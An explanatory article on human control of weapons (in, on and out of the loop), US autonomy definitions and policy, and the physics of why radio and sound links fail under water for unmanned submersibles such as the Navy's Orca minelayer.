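# Human control of weapons in, on and out of the loop, and the loss of contact with underwater vehicles

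## Weapons, underwater vehicles and the steps of an attack

Human control of a weapon means, roughly, that a person has an effective say in what it attacks and when. Military planners, lawyers and campaigners commonly describe this control in terms of a "loop". A person in the loop must approve each attack, a person on the loop can stop an attack, and a person out of the loop can do neither once the weapon is active. Approving or stopping an attack depends on messages passing between the weapon and the person. Under water, these messages travel slowly, arrive at intervals or never arrive. The US Navy has bought prototypes of a large unmanned submersible that it wants to use to lay armed mines.

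### The steps of an attack

In an attack, a person or a machine has to detect an object, track it, identify it, select it as a target, decide to use force, engage it (apply the force) and assess the result. Armed forces divide and name these steps differently, but these seven are enough here. Most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on only two of them, selecting and engaging.

Navies have already split the work of minehunting between people and machines. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005), a study by a US scientific advisory body, describes the Remote Minehunting System, a diesel craft of almost 14,000 pounds that the US Navy planned to launch from destroyers. The craft runs half submerged along a preprogrammed route ahead of the ship, towing a set of sonars and an optical sensor. Its onboard computers detect, classify and locate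 minelike objects. It then radios the images and positions to the destroyer, where further processing determines whether each object is a mine. An operator can start this processing, or it can run automatically.

The Remote Minehunting System only finds mines. To carry the example through to the end, suppose that the ship then sends out a small expendable vehicle with an explosive charge. A person or a machine could do each job:

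| Step | A person does it | A machine does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sonar operator notices an echo on a screen | Software flags every echo above a set strength |
| Track | The operator plots the object on a chart | Software updates the position at each sonar pass |
| Identify | An analyst studies the image and calls it a mine or a rock | Software compares the image with stored mine shapes |
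| Select | An officer picks the mines that block the ship's route | Software ranks the mines by distance from the route |
| Decide | The officer orders the destruction of one mine | Software applies a standing rule: destroy every confirmed mine on the route |
| Engage | A pilot steers the charge to the mine and fires it | The charge vehicle homes on the position and detonates |
| Assess | The operator looks at a fresh image | Software compares images from before and after |

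Any mixture of the two columns is possible, so "who controls this weapon?" is usually too coarse a question. The information the person relies on also matters. An officer who orders an object destroyed because software labelled it a mine has made the decision, but would probably have given the same order if the label were wrong.

The machine's entry for "decide" is a little odd, because a person did decide something earlier, by setting a rule for a class of objects rather than judging this one. One of the main disputes about underwater weapons is whether such a rule amounts to human control.

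The Remote Minehunting System can leave identification to people on the destroyer because it stays at the surface, has an air-breathing engine and carries a radio. The National Research Council points out that people usually count it as an underwater vehicle, although it is really a surface one. A vehicle at depth has no such easy way to contact people on a ship.

### Control loops

The "loop" in these phrases comes from control engineering. A control loop senses the state of something, decides on a correction, acts and senses again, so that the result of each action feeds into the next decision as feedback. For example, a submersible set to hold a depth of 50 metres measures the water pressure, calculates that it is two metres too deep, tilts its fins and measures again. This loop runs entirely on board, and no person needs to know about it.

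A pilot who steers a submersible by camera is part of a larger control loop, which Abdullah, Blow and colleagues (2024) describe in *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics*. The operator perceives feedback from the remote site and issues commands, the robot interprets and executes them, and a communication link connects the two. Each cycle uses the link twice, once to send the picture to the operator and once to send the command to the robot.

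When the link is slow, the pilot steers by an old picture. Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, from his work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1970s, proposed laying a "predictor" display over the slow video or sonar picture. In simulation experiments, the display gave good control in conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible. A designer can therefore partly work around delay, but the display still needs some pictures to reach the pilot and some commands to reach the vehicle, so it can't help when both stop.

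The depth-keeping loop sits inside the pilot's loop. If the link is cut, the pilot's loop opens but the depth-keeping loop keeps running. An unmanned weapon that loses contact may therefore still work normally as a machine, losing only the control that depended on a person.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation here means that a machine does a set task in a set way. Autonomy means that a machine chooses its own action based on what it senses, within limits set by people, without first getting a person's approval. The border between the two is blurred, and engineers often use "autonomous" for both.

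The US Navy's semiautonomous hydrographic reconnaissance vehicle, which weighs 80 pounds and surveys coastal waters, is an example of automation because it visits a list of waypoints that its operator enters on a laptop. The National Research Council wrote in 2005 that unmanned underwater vehicles running by themselves did not yet have adaptive or intelligent capabilities. Developers were then working on a control system that would let the Navy vehicle follow a plume in the water to its source. That would make it autonomous in the stricter sense, because nobody could chart its route before it left.

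*Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) describes a hypothetical mission at three degrees of autonomy. The vehicle must travel from point a to point d via b and c, through a strong current and around obstacles. The fully autonomous version compares its arrival time at each point with the schedule, and if it is late, it replans and changes its priorities. The semi-autonomous version finds its own path and avoids collisions, but an operator rearranges the tasks. In the third version, a person does all the steering and thinking.

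They then scored the three vehicles on three published scales of autonomy and concluded that none of the scales properly captured the differences between them. The Draper Laboratory scale gave all three vehicles the same result. It measures what a vehicle can do, regardless of where the ability comes from, and a vehicle with an excellent link and a helpful operator can do the same things as one that plans for itself. This matters a good deal for weapons, because two vehicles may perform identically in every trial with a working link and then behave quite differently once the link fails.

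Autonomy is also different from intelligence. Atyabi and colleagues quote Clough, an aircraft researcher, who observed that bacteria are quite autonomous and also stupid. A naval mine is similar. Atyabi and colleagues define autonomy as an agent's ability to generate its own purposes without outside instructions. In the weapons debate, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition is less demanding, and a very simple device could meet it.

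A machine can move autonomously without using force autonomously, and the reverse is also possible. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024) describes a pair of systems that shows both. The US Navy wants an unmanned submersible called Orca to covertly lay a planned mine called Hammerhead. Orca would travel without a crew and attack nothing itself. Hammerhead would be tethered to the seabed with an antisubmarine torpedo inside it. If it works as mines generally do, its own sensors will trigger the launch, with nobody watching. An armed vehicle could also find its own way across an ocean but fire only after a person approves. When a navy calls a vehicle autonomous, it is normally describing how the vehicle navigates, which leaves open who or what releases the weapon.

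### Vehicles, torpedoes and mines

An unmanned underwater vehicle, or UUV, is a submersible with nobody aboard. The oldest working type is the remotely operated vehicle, which is connected to a ship by a cable. The cable carries power down and television pictures up, and a pilot on the surface steers. This gives the pilot fine control, but the ship has to stay with the vehicle throughout. Abdullah and colleagues report that people still remotely operate the vehicles in over 75% of subsea missions. Their review deals mostly with inspection, mapping and science, so the figure is a poor guide to military practice.

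An untethered vehicle has no cable, so it avoids cable drag and doesn't need a ship in constant attendance. This makes it attractive for routine, preprogrammed tasks, but it also lacks the best communication line available under water. The National Research Council concluded that an untethered system in the ocean needs much more autonomy than one on the surface or in the air, because water limits how much data can pass.

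The US Navy sorts untethered vehicles by size. Small and medium ones are 3 to 21 inches in diameter, and submarines, surface ships or larger UUVs can launch and recover them, according to Navy budget text republished by HigherGov, a site on government contracts. The upper limit comes from the standard torpedo tube, which is 21 inches wide. Large vehicles are too wide for the tube. The Snakehead prototype, for example, is about four feet in diameter, according to Maritime Magazines. Orca, which is in the extra-large class, is 51 feet long, has room for a further 34-foot payload module, and would leave directly from a pier.

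An underwater vehicle's size affects human control indirectly, through the amount of energy it can carry. The National Research Council found that the main limit on the Navy's torpedo-sized minehunting vehicles was endurance, which depended largely on the space for batteries. A bigger vehicle can stay out longer and travel farther from its operators.

Despite its prominence, the extra-large unmanned minelayer is still at the prototype stage. The US Navy ordered five Orca prototypes in the 2019 budget year, and in 2024 it still planned to buy one more each year from 2026 to 2029. Defense Daily's *Spending Plan Outlines How Navy Seeks To Expand UUV Production* reports that a later Pentagon plan for spending money from a 2025 budget law expands the production of underwater vehicles but moves away from Orca. *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress,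 traces part of the Orca programme's trouble to requirements that the Navy fixed too early. It also finds that decades of Navy research on robotic systems led to few acquisition programmes.

Torpedoes and mines, by contrast, are old and common. A torpedo is a self-propelled underwater weapon with a warhead, and the National Research Council calls it the most obvious example of an unmanned underwater vehicle in naval warfare. Some torpedoes trail a wire that the launching vessel can use to steer them. Between 1998 and 2003 the US Navy used a minehunting vehicle, the Near-Term Mine Reconnaissance System, that borrowed this technology and kept the tether. The main difference was that the crew recovered the vehicle. A mine stays where it is placed and explodes when a target comes near, although Hammerhead releases a torpedo instead. These two weapons raised most of the questions about control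 long before anyone spoke of autonomous weapons.

### Ten levels of automation

The idea that human control comes in degrees also has an underwater origin. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), of MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, reviewed how people and computers could share the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. (A teleoperator is a machine that a person works from a distance.) The tasks they had in mind were searching, recovering objects and manipulating things on the seabed. According to the abstract, they paid particular attention to "supervisory control", in which a computer on the vehicle does the work for short stretches while a person gives it goals, watches and steps in at intervals. Weapons do not appear in the abstract.

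People at the time tended to think that a system was either automated or it was not, and O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* gives this as the reason why Sheridan and Verplank proposed a graded scale. It has ten levels. In the paraphrase by Atyabi and colleagues, a person does everything at level 1, and at levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, then fewer options, then a single suggestion. The part of the scale that matters most for weapons begins in the middle:

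- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves.
- Level 6: the operator has a limited time to veto before the computer acts.
- Level 7: the computer acts and then informs the operator.
- Level 10: the computer does everything and ignores the operator.

Levels 5 and 6 are close relatives of the person in the loop and on the loop.

Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, though its creators had never meant it to. A single number also poorly describes a system that does several jobs. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. In an attack, each step would have its own level of automation. The Remote Minehunting System would score high on detection and either high or low on identification,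 depending on how the crew set it up. Parasuraman and his colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing their work.

The middle levels also all depend on messages, which is easy to miss on land. At level 5 the machine must receive an approval, at level 6 it must receive any veto in time, and at level 7 it must send back a report. Without these messages, a level 5 weapon does nothing, while a level 6 weapon waits through a veto period that nobody can use and then acts. For the operator, who hears nothing, the level 6 weapon is effectively at level 10.

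A text from HFES, the professional society for human factors research, divides a supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. With an underwater vehicle, planning and programming can take place before launch, and learning can take place afterward if the vehicle returns. Monitoring, diagnosing and intervening are what people usually mean by control of a weapon, but they require contact during the mission, so a supervisor can't do them when the link is lost.

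## What in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop mean

The loop terms apply to weapons the distinction between approval and veto that separates levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

### Three definitions and a test

The usual starting point is Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the campaign group wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorts robotic weapons by the part a person plays:

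- **Human in the loop:** the weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command".
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon selects targets and delivers force while an operator oversees it and can override it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the weapon selects targets and delivers force "without any human input or interaction".

These definitions describe what the person does, which can be hard to see from outside because an operator watching a screen looks much the same in the loop as on the loop. The categories are usually easier to tell apart by what the weapon does when the person gives no order. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack. With a human on or out of the loop, it does, but only a human on the loop can still order it to stop.

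A weapon may receive no message because the operator is asleep, distracted or happy to let the attack go ahead, or because the link has failed. The weapon's input is the same in every case, so while the link is broken, a weapon with the human on the loop becomes one with the human out of the loop.

The Patriot, a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, can run in more than one mode. In manual mode, its computers track a target and recommend an engagement, but it launches only when an operator gives the command, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it launches at targets that meet its criteria unless the operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. These labels describe the operator's role in a particular mode, but not how well the operator controls the weapon. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli,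 2026) cites an argument that Patriot crews trust the automation so readily that they effectively hand control to it.

The US Navy first installed the Phalanx on a ship in 1980. It is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute at incoming missiles and aircraft. The Navy describes it as able to search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill by itself, which is nearly the whole sequence of an attack. Once the crew has set it to automatic, it fires unless a sailor stops it, so the sailor is on the loop but has only seconds to act.

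Published descriptions of similar weapons are often too vague for the test. Human Rights Watch writes that people supervising such defences accept or override the computer's plan, which leaves unclear what happens if the operator does nothing. A plan that needs acceptance would lapse, while one that has to be overridden would go ahead. Israel's Iron Dome needs acceptance, because an operator must give the command to fire almost immediately. For the C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx, the accounts conflict. A US Army publication said that an operator certified each target, while Peter Singer, who writes on robotic warfare, described an operator with only a veto and half a second to use it. The operator of Germany's Mantis guns "only has to monitor" them, and Human Rights Watch could not establish whether that included the power to override. If it did not, the operator was out of the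 loop even while monitoring the guns.

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto its target. It has been able to detect and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s. People choose where to send it and what sort of radar signal it should look for. As writers usually describe it, the Harpy then attacks a matching radar without further human approval, and people cannot call it off, so the human is out of the loop. Noah Tan's July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls it arguably an autonomous weapon under the US definition.

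Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. This is hard to reconcile with the Harpy, unless the term requires more than the absence of a person. Elsewhere the group did add a requirement, following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who calls a machine automatic if it runs through a set sequence in a structured environment and autonomous if it can cope with an open one. On this basis, the group classed the Phalanx and similar weapons as automatic. The test of silence does not depend on how sophisticated the weapon is, which seems right for the question of human control.

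When BAE Systems, a British arms company, tested an armed boat that steers itself, it kept a human in the loop, meaning the boat needed a person's approval before it could fire. Naval Today, a trade news site, reports that the company fitted its Nautomate control software to a 14-metre fast boat and ran two scenarios. In one, the boat patrolled an area, identified a simulated threat by itself and chased it. In the other, an operator identified the target as a threat and authorised an attack on that target only. The software then aimed and fired the gun from about a kilometre away.

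BAE says that the software scored direct hits at that range, while a former Royal Marine working the gun by hand had to move in to about 500 metres to do as well. The company's own figures measure marksmanship rather than judgement about targets. BAE also uses the Nautomate architecture in its Herne underwater vehicle, where an approval step would be harder to keep because the approval has to reach the vehicle underwater.

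### The nearest US terms

The US military has its own vocabulary. It comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive with the number 3000.09 that replaced a version from 2012. The directive defines three relevant terms:

- A **semi-autonomous weapon system**, once active, "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
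- An **autonomous weapon system**, as defined earlier, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous system whose design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) set the two vocabularies side by side. With the test of silence added, the comparison looks like this:

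| Place of the person | If the person says nothing | If the person orders a stop | Nearest US term |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The weapon holds its fire | The weapon holds its fire | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | The weapon attacks | The weapon stops, if the order arrives in time | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | The weapon attacks | The order has no effect | Autonomous, without operator supervision |

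The match is only approximate, partly because the US term "autonomous" covers both of the lower rows. It applies to a Phalanx that a sailor can switch off and to a Harpy that nobody can recall, so knowing that a navy has an autonomous weapon is not enough to know whether anyone can stop it.

Human Rights Watch calls a weapon "fully autonomous" if the human is out of the loop, or if the human is nominally on the loop but the supervision is too limited to count. It judges whether the supervision works, while the Department of Defense classifies a weapon by what its designers provided. The department's directive requires that operators can intervene even when the weapon system fails, and it lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure. Together, these passages suggest that a weapon which operators can't stop once the link goes down was never "operator-supervised" in US terms,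 even while the link worked, and would be classed as an autonomous weapon.

"Semi-autonomous" is also broader than "in the loop". The operator has to select the target, but the weapon may track it, prioritize among selected targets, choose when to fire and home in. The operator may also select a group. The directive's example is a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, so an operator could pick a flotilla and let the weapon decide which ship to hit and when, without further approval. Under the stricter definition, in which a person approves each attack, there would be no human in the loop unless approving the flotilla counts as approving the attack on every ship in it.

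A general class of targets, or a specific type such as one model of tank, is too broad to count as a specific target group. This is the best reason for classing the Harpy as autonomous under the US definitions, because its operators choose a type of radar and a place, and the Harpy selects the individual radar. A weapon ordered to attack any submarine of a certain class would also count as autonomous. In 2013 Human Rights Watch described the semi-autonomous category as covering "types of targets", but the 2023 text rules out that reading.

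The word "intended" also matters, because the US definition of semi-autonomous depends on how people mean to use a weapon, whereas Human Rights Watch defines its categories by what a weapon can do. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement, which would put the operator in the loop. Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot could not fire without a human command, though an engineering journal reported that it had an automatic mode in which it could make that decision itself. An outsider who inspects such a weapon can learn what it is able to do, but to know its category they would also need to know which mode it is set to and what orders its operators have.

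The US Department of Defense excludes mines from the directive, along with munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance through a wire. The US definitions therefore do not apply to an ordinary sea mine, even though it is a very clear case of a human out of the loop. Such a mine attacks without communicating with an operator and cannot be ordered to stop.

### The dispute over which loop

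So far, "the loop" has meant the decision to attack a particular target. Critics object that people rarely state this definition, and that whether a human is in, on or out of the loop changes if the loop is defined differently.

The AMRAAM, a US air-to-air missile, shows why it can be hard to say whether a person is in the loop. A pilot chooses an aircraft on a radar display and launches the missile, often from too far away to see the target. The missile flies towards where the target should be, switches on its own radar for the last part of the flight, finds the aircraft and steers into it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop means the decision to attack, because the missile doesn't launch without a command, but not if it means the final search and homing, which the missile carries out without further input from the pilot.

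The Department of Defense classes "fire and forget" missiles of this sort as semi-autonomous, provided crews rely on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. Human control here therefore consists largely of aiming and timing the shot well. A crew that fired the same missile blindly into crowded airspace would have a much weaker claim to have selected the target.

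DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, uses the example of a car to argue that the same system can have a person in the loop or on the loop, depending on which process is meant. Adaptive cruise control adjusts the throttle and brakes to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving, which includes steering and choosing to switch the system on. If the process is only the control of speed and distance, the driver who watches it is on the loop.

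DiNapoli finds the same ambiguity in the US Air Force's plan for uncrewed aircraft that fly beside a crewed fighter. A former Air Force secretary compared the pilot's role to calling plays for a team, and one might say this places the pilot on the loop. But a pilot who calls a play has given an initial order, and Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, considers a person who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop. At the other extreme, James Baker, whom DiNapoli quotes, argues in a book on AI and national security that a human is always in the loop, since a human writes the first code and chooses to deploy the machine.

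Sean Welsh, who writes on the ethics of military robots, separates two loops that these arguments often confuse. In the policy loop, people decide what the weapon may attack and under what conditions. The firing loop contains the decision to fire at a particular target. With the Harpy, people are in the policy loop but out of the firing loop. With the AMRAAM, they are in both until the missile leaves the aircraft. Two informed people can therefore disagree about the same weapon without either getting a fact wrong, because one is thinking of the officers who set the rule and the other of the machine that applies it.

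Heather Roff, a political scientist who studies autonomous weapons, has complained that the phrase "in the loop" hides the real question. The complaint has some force, because the phrase establishes only that a person has a place in a process, not what the person decides or whether they understand enough to decide it. DiNapoli similarly argues that the phrase sets no minimum standard, so it covers both an informed officer and someone who presses a button whenever a red light comes on. He draws on a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who list nine roles that a human in the loop may play, including correcting the system's errors and being a "warm body" whose job the arrangement preserves.

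DiNapoli adds that focusing on the operator lets designers escape notice. In 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but the US transport safety board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Humans were in the loop throughout, but knowing that does little to explain the accident.

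The terms work once the speaker says which function the human performs and when. People can argue about whether the AMRAAM "has a human in the loop", so it is clearer to say that a pilot must choose the aircraft before launch and the missile then finds it without help. The table describes the other weapons in the same way.

| Weapon and mode | Who sets the rule for what it may attack? | Who chooses this target? | Who guides the weapon or its aim? |
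|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, manual | People | The operator, before launch | The system |
| Phalanx, automatic | People | The system, subject to a veto | The system |
| AMRAAM | People | The pilot, before launch | The missile, by its own radar at the end |
| Harpy | People | The Harpy | The Harpy |
| BAE's boat, in the firing trial | People | The operator, before firing | The software |

The column about the rule is the same for every weapon. This is a problem for Baker's argument, because if writing the code or ordering the deployment is enough, every weapon has a human in the loop and the phrase no longer distinguishes between weapons. The column about guidance is also nearly uniform, because machines have steered munitions for decades. The weapons differ in who chooses the particular target, so the loop terms should refer to that function unless someone states otherwise.

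Stating which moment a label describes matters most when the link may fail partway through an attack. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could carry on after losing the radio signal, pick among the targets and detonate on impact. A human was in the loop when choosing the target group and out of it for the last part of the attack, so either label alone would mislead.

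The reply covers the person's position relative to the loop but not how well they judge, so Roff's and DiNapoli's complaint about quality still applies. DiNapoli also expects the relevant loop to become harder to identify as general-purpose AI takes over many functions at once. That is plausible, and it would make the table longer, but people who wanted to know whether they controlled such a weapon would still have to work through its functions, whatever they called the result.

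### What US policy requires

Many people believe that US policy requires a human in the loop, an idea that Human Rights Watch helped to spread. In a press release, Human Rights Watch (2013) said that the 2012 directive "requires a human being to be 'in-the-loop'" for decisions about lethal force, and it made the same claim in its longer review of the policy.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) did not contain that requirement. It called for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the 2023 version keeps the phrase. Exercising that judgement might mean approving each shot, or it might mean deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then fires by itself. According to DiNapoli, the word "loop" does not appear in the department's policy.

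The misreading is understandable. As Human Rights Watch itself explained, the 2012 version by default confined autonomous weapons to non-lethal force against equipment unless senior officials approved an exception, which it called in effect a moratorium. But the default also allowed human-supervised weapons such as the Phalanx to fire in local defence without individual approval, which is a human on the loop. The 2023 version requires senior officials' approval for most other autonomous weapons, which implies that policy permits them.

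Narrower rules cover particular missions. DiNapoli recounts that in 2021 an officer working on defences against small drones told reporters that the military lacked the authority to have a human out of the loop. A 2024 White House framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. In 2024 the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

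US practice may still be closer to the popular belief than the directive's text is. Just Security interprets the directive as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report that the US has deployed one. It also notes that the Pentagon has never directly denied deploying one.

### Proposals to revise the definitions in 2026

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. This prompted new proposals about what the terms should cover. Existing usage was inconsistent. For example, *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous just after stating that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

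Bondar and Mande want to extend the term "autonomous weapon system" to software that selects targets and directs weapons. They note that the US definition is based on what a system does and doesn't mention what it is made of. Military software can already combine sensor reports and assign targets to drones, and they expect that it will soon choose targets and order strikes with no operator in the loop. They argue that such software would be selecting and engaging targets, so the definition should cover it even though the drone carrying the explosive only follows the software's directions.

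The gap is real, though perhaps smaller than the proposal suggests. A drone that attacks a target from a list might pass for semi-autonomous if nobody asks who wrote the list. But the semi-autonomous category requires an operator to select the target, and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the current directive defines an operator as a person. A program therefore can't stand in for one. The proposal would also have the directive cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which is more doubtful. This goes well beyond selecting and engaging targets and could include a program that only sorts photographs for an analyst. A category that broad would be of little use for determining who controls an attack.

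DiNapoli would stop using the loop terms and make "meaningful human control" the standard for AI in targeting. People would exercise this control by various means and at different stages, including the design and testing of the system. He argues that the Pentagon already applies such a standard in a disjointed way. His proposal directly addresses the quality of human control, which the loop terms leave out. But states and campaigners dispute what meaningful human control requires, and Just Security calls the phrase as ambiguous as "appropriate levels of human judgment". The standard also doesn't replace the test of silence, because a commander who has thoroughly tested a weapon and understands it well still needs to know whether it will fire when the link goes down.

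Tan's proposals in Just Security are more modest. He would keep the definitions and clarify how they apply, including to "agentic" AI systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. His more useful suggestion concerns the "specific target group". Suppose that aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it twenty minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander selected a group, but it no longer exists in the form the commander saw, and Tan thinks that letting the drones hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it would arguably break the chain of human judgement.

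The directive doesn't specify how long a selection remains valid. Twenty minutes was enough to cause the problem on land, and a slow underwater vehicle could take far longer to reach a group of ships that can also move.

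## Why communication fails under water

If a target selection becomes outdated while a weapon is in the air, an operator can correct it by radio. Under water the correction may never arrive, because seawater conducts electricity and a few centimetres of it block most radio signals.

### How seawater absorbs radio

A radio wave consists of oscillating electric and magnetic fields, and it loses almost no energy to air. Seawater contains dissolved salt, mostly as sodium and chloride ions, which are charged and can move. The wave's electric field pushes the ions back and forth, they collide with water molecules, and the wave's energy turns into heat. The moving ions also form a current, and its field partly cancels the wave deeper in the water.

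Physicists describe this loss by the skin depth, the distance over which a wave's amplitude falls to 1/e (about 37%) of its starting value. *Introduction to Electromagnetic Theory and the Physics of Conducting Solids* (2017), a textbook, derives it from Maxwell's equations. In a good conductor, the wave dies away as quickly as it oscillates, so it loses most of its strength within a sixth of a wavelength. The skin depth is

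δ = 1 / √(π f μ σ)

where f is the frequency in hertz, μ is the magnetic permeability (practically the same in seawater as in empty space, 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre) and σ is the conductivity. *Surface electromagnetic waves at gradual interfaces between lossy media* (2021) gives 4 siemens per metre as the usual assumption for seawater. With these values, the skin depth in metres is about 252 divided by the square root of the frequency.

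| Frequency | Typical use | Skin depth | Depth at which a millionth of the power is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | AM broadcasting | 0.25 m | 1.7 m |
| 20 kHz | Naval shore stations | 1.8 m | 12 m |
| 76 Hz | A former US submarine transmitter | 29 m | 200 m |

Because of the square root, a signal needs a hundredth of the frequency to go ten times deeper. The conductivity of seawater also varies. *Investigation on Radio Wave Propagation in Shallow Seawater* (2016) uses 5 siemens per metre, which would make every depth in the table about a tenth smaller. Seawater conducts roughly a thousand times better than fresh water, so a radio that works in a lake may be useless in the sea.

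Powerful shore stations at around 20 kHz reach submarines a few tens of metres down, after the signal has crossed several skin depths, so the textbook simplifies when it treats the skin depth as the greatest depth at which a submarine can receive a signal. But these low frequencies carry little data, about 300 bits a second. At 76 Hz, the US Navy could send only a few characters a minute, and it used them mainly to tell a submarine to make contact some other way. The transmitter, which operated until 2004, needed antennas tens of kilometres long. No submarine or underwater vehicle could carry such an antenna, so the link ran only from shore to submarine.

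Satellite links use much higher frequencies, generally above several hundred megahertz. The simple formula is less accurate there, but *Cellular Communications in Ocean Waves for Maritime Internet of Things* (2020) uses a fuller one and finds a penetration depth of about one centimetre at 1 GHz. The first metre of water is a hundred times that depth and would reduce the power of a 1 GHz satellite signal by a factor of about 10⁸⁷, which no transmitter or receiver can make up for. GPS uses slightly higher frequencies, so a submerged vehicle loses its position fixes along with its satellite link, and the error in its position estimate begins to grow.

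The ways around the absorption are all limited. A signal between two divers a kilometre apart and two metres down can lose less strength than the formula suggests, because it can go up into the air, travel along the surface and come down again. A similar path exists along the seabed, which conducts less well than the water. Simulations in *Surface electromagnetic waves at gradual interfaces between lossy media* suggest that a 10 kHz signal could be usable for about 500 metres along a sandy bottom. *Transmission of high-definition video signals underwater using surface electromagnetic waves* (2022) reports live video through slightly salty pool water. The signal had a propagation length of 8 metres, compared with an ordinary skin depth of 20 centimetres, and the experimenters expected a 10-watt transmitter to reach at least 8 metres in seawater. That range might help at a docking station but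 is of little use to a vehicle out on a mission.

### Sound

Sound is the only wireless signal that can carry messages far through seawater in both directions. *Underwater acoustic communications* (Li, Chitre and Stojanovic, 2025) reports that it can cover tens or even hundreds of kilometres. An acoustic modem turns data into sound and back.

Sound moves through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so it takes 6.7 seconds to cover 10 kilometres. An operator at that distance who sends the vehicle a query waits at least 13.3 seconds for the reply. A radio signal in air would make the same round trip in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

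Sound also carries little data over long distances. Water absorbs high-frequency sound more strongly than low-frequency sound, so a long link has to use low frequencies. Background noise from ships, breaking waves and turbulence is stronger at low frequencies, which leaves a usable band that narrows with distance. Li and colleagues calculate that a single 100-kilometre link has about 1 kHz of bandwidth, while a chain of ten 10-kilometre links has about 10 kHz. A chain of relays can therefore carry more data, but it requires placing the relays in advance.

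A survey of commercial modems, *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), shows the same trade-off. Modems at 1 to 10 kHz can reach tens or even hundreds of kilometres, at tens to hundreds of bits a second. Those at 10 to 100 kHz send kilobits a second over a few kilometres, and above 100 kHz the range drops to tens of metres. *Above and Below* (2026) cites off-the-shelf modems with rates of up to 62.5 kilobits a second, but those rates may not hold at the modems' maximum range.

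Data rates over 10 kilometres seem to have risen slowly. In 2005, the National Research Council reported reliable rates of 2 to 3 kilobits a second in the open ocean, and 10 kilobits a second with large arrays of receivers in special circumstances. Twenty years later, Li and colleagues give the example of "a few kilobits per second over 10 km". The comparison is rough, since neither figure comes from a standard test, but it suggests that the water limits the rate more than the electronics do.

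Sound bounces off the surface and the seabed, so the receiver picks up the original signal followed by echoes spread over tens of milliseconds, which overlap with the next part of the message. A simple modem pauses after each tone to let the echoes die out, which slows transmission. A more complex one estimates the pattern of echoes and subtracts it, but the pattern can change within about a tenth of a second. Movement adds a Doppler shift (the change in pitch one hears as a siren passes), and because sound travels much more slowly than radio waves, this shift is around 100,000 times more pronounced than in mobile radio on land.

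Vertical links suffer much less from echoes, and engineers have used them to send video up from deep water. A ship directly above a vehicle may therefore have a much better connection than one at the same distance to the side. The National Research Council said that in shallow water, where the surface and bottom are both close, even 2 kilobits a second was achievable only in very special circumstances. This is a problem for navies, which want many of these vehicles for work near coasts.

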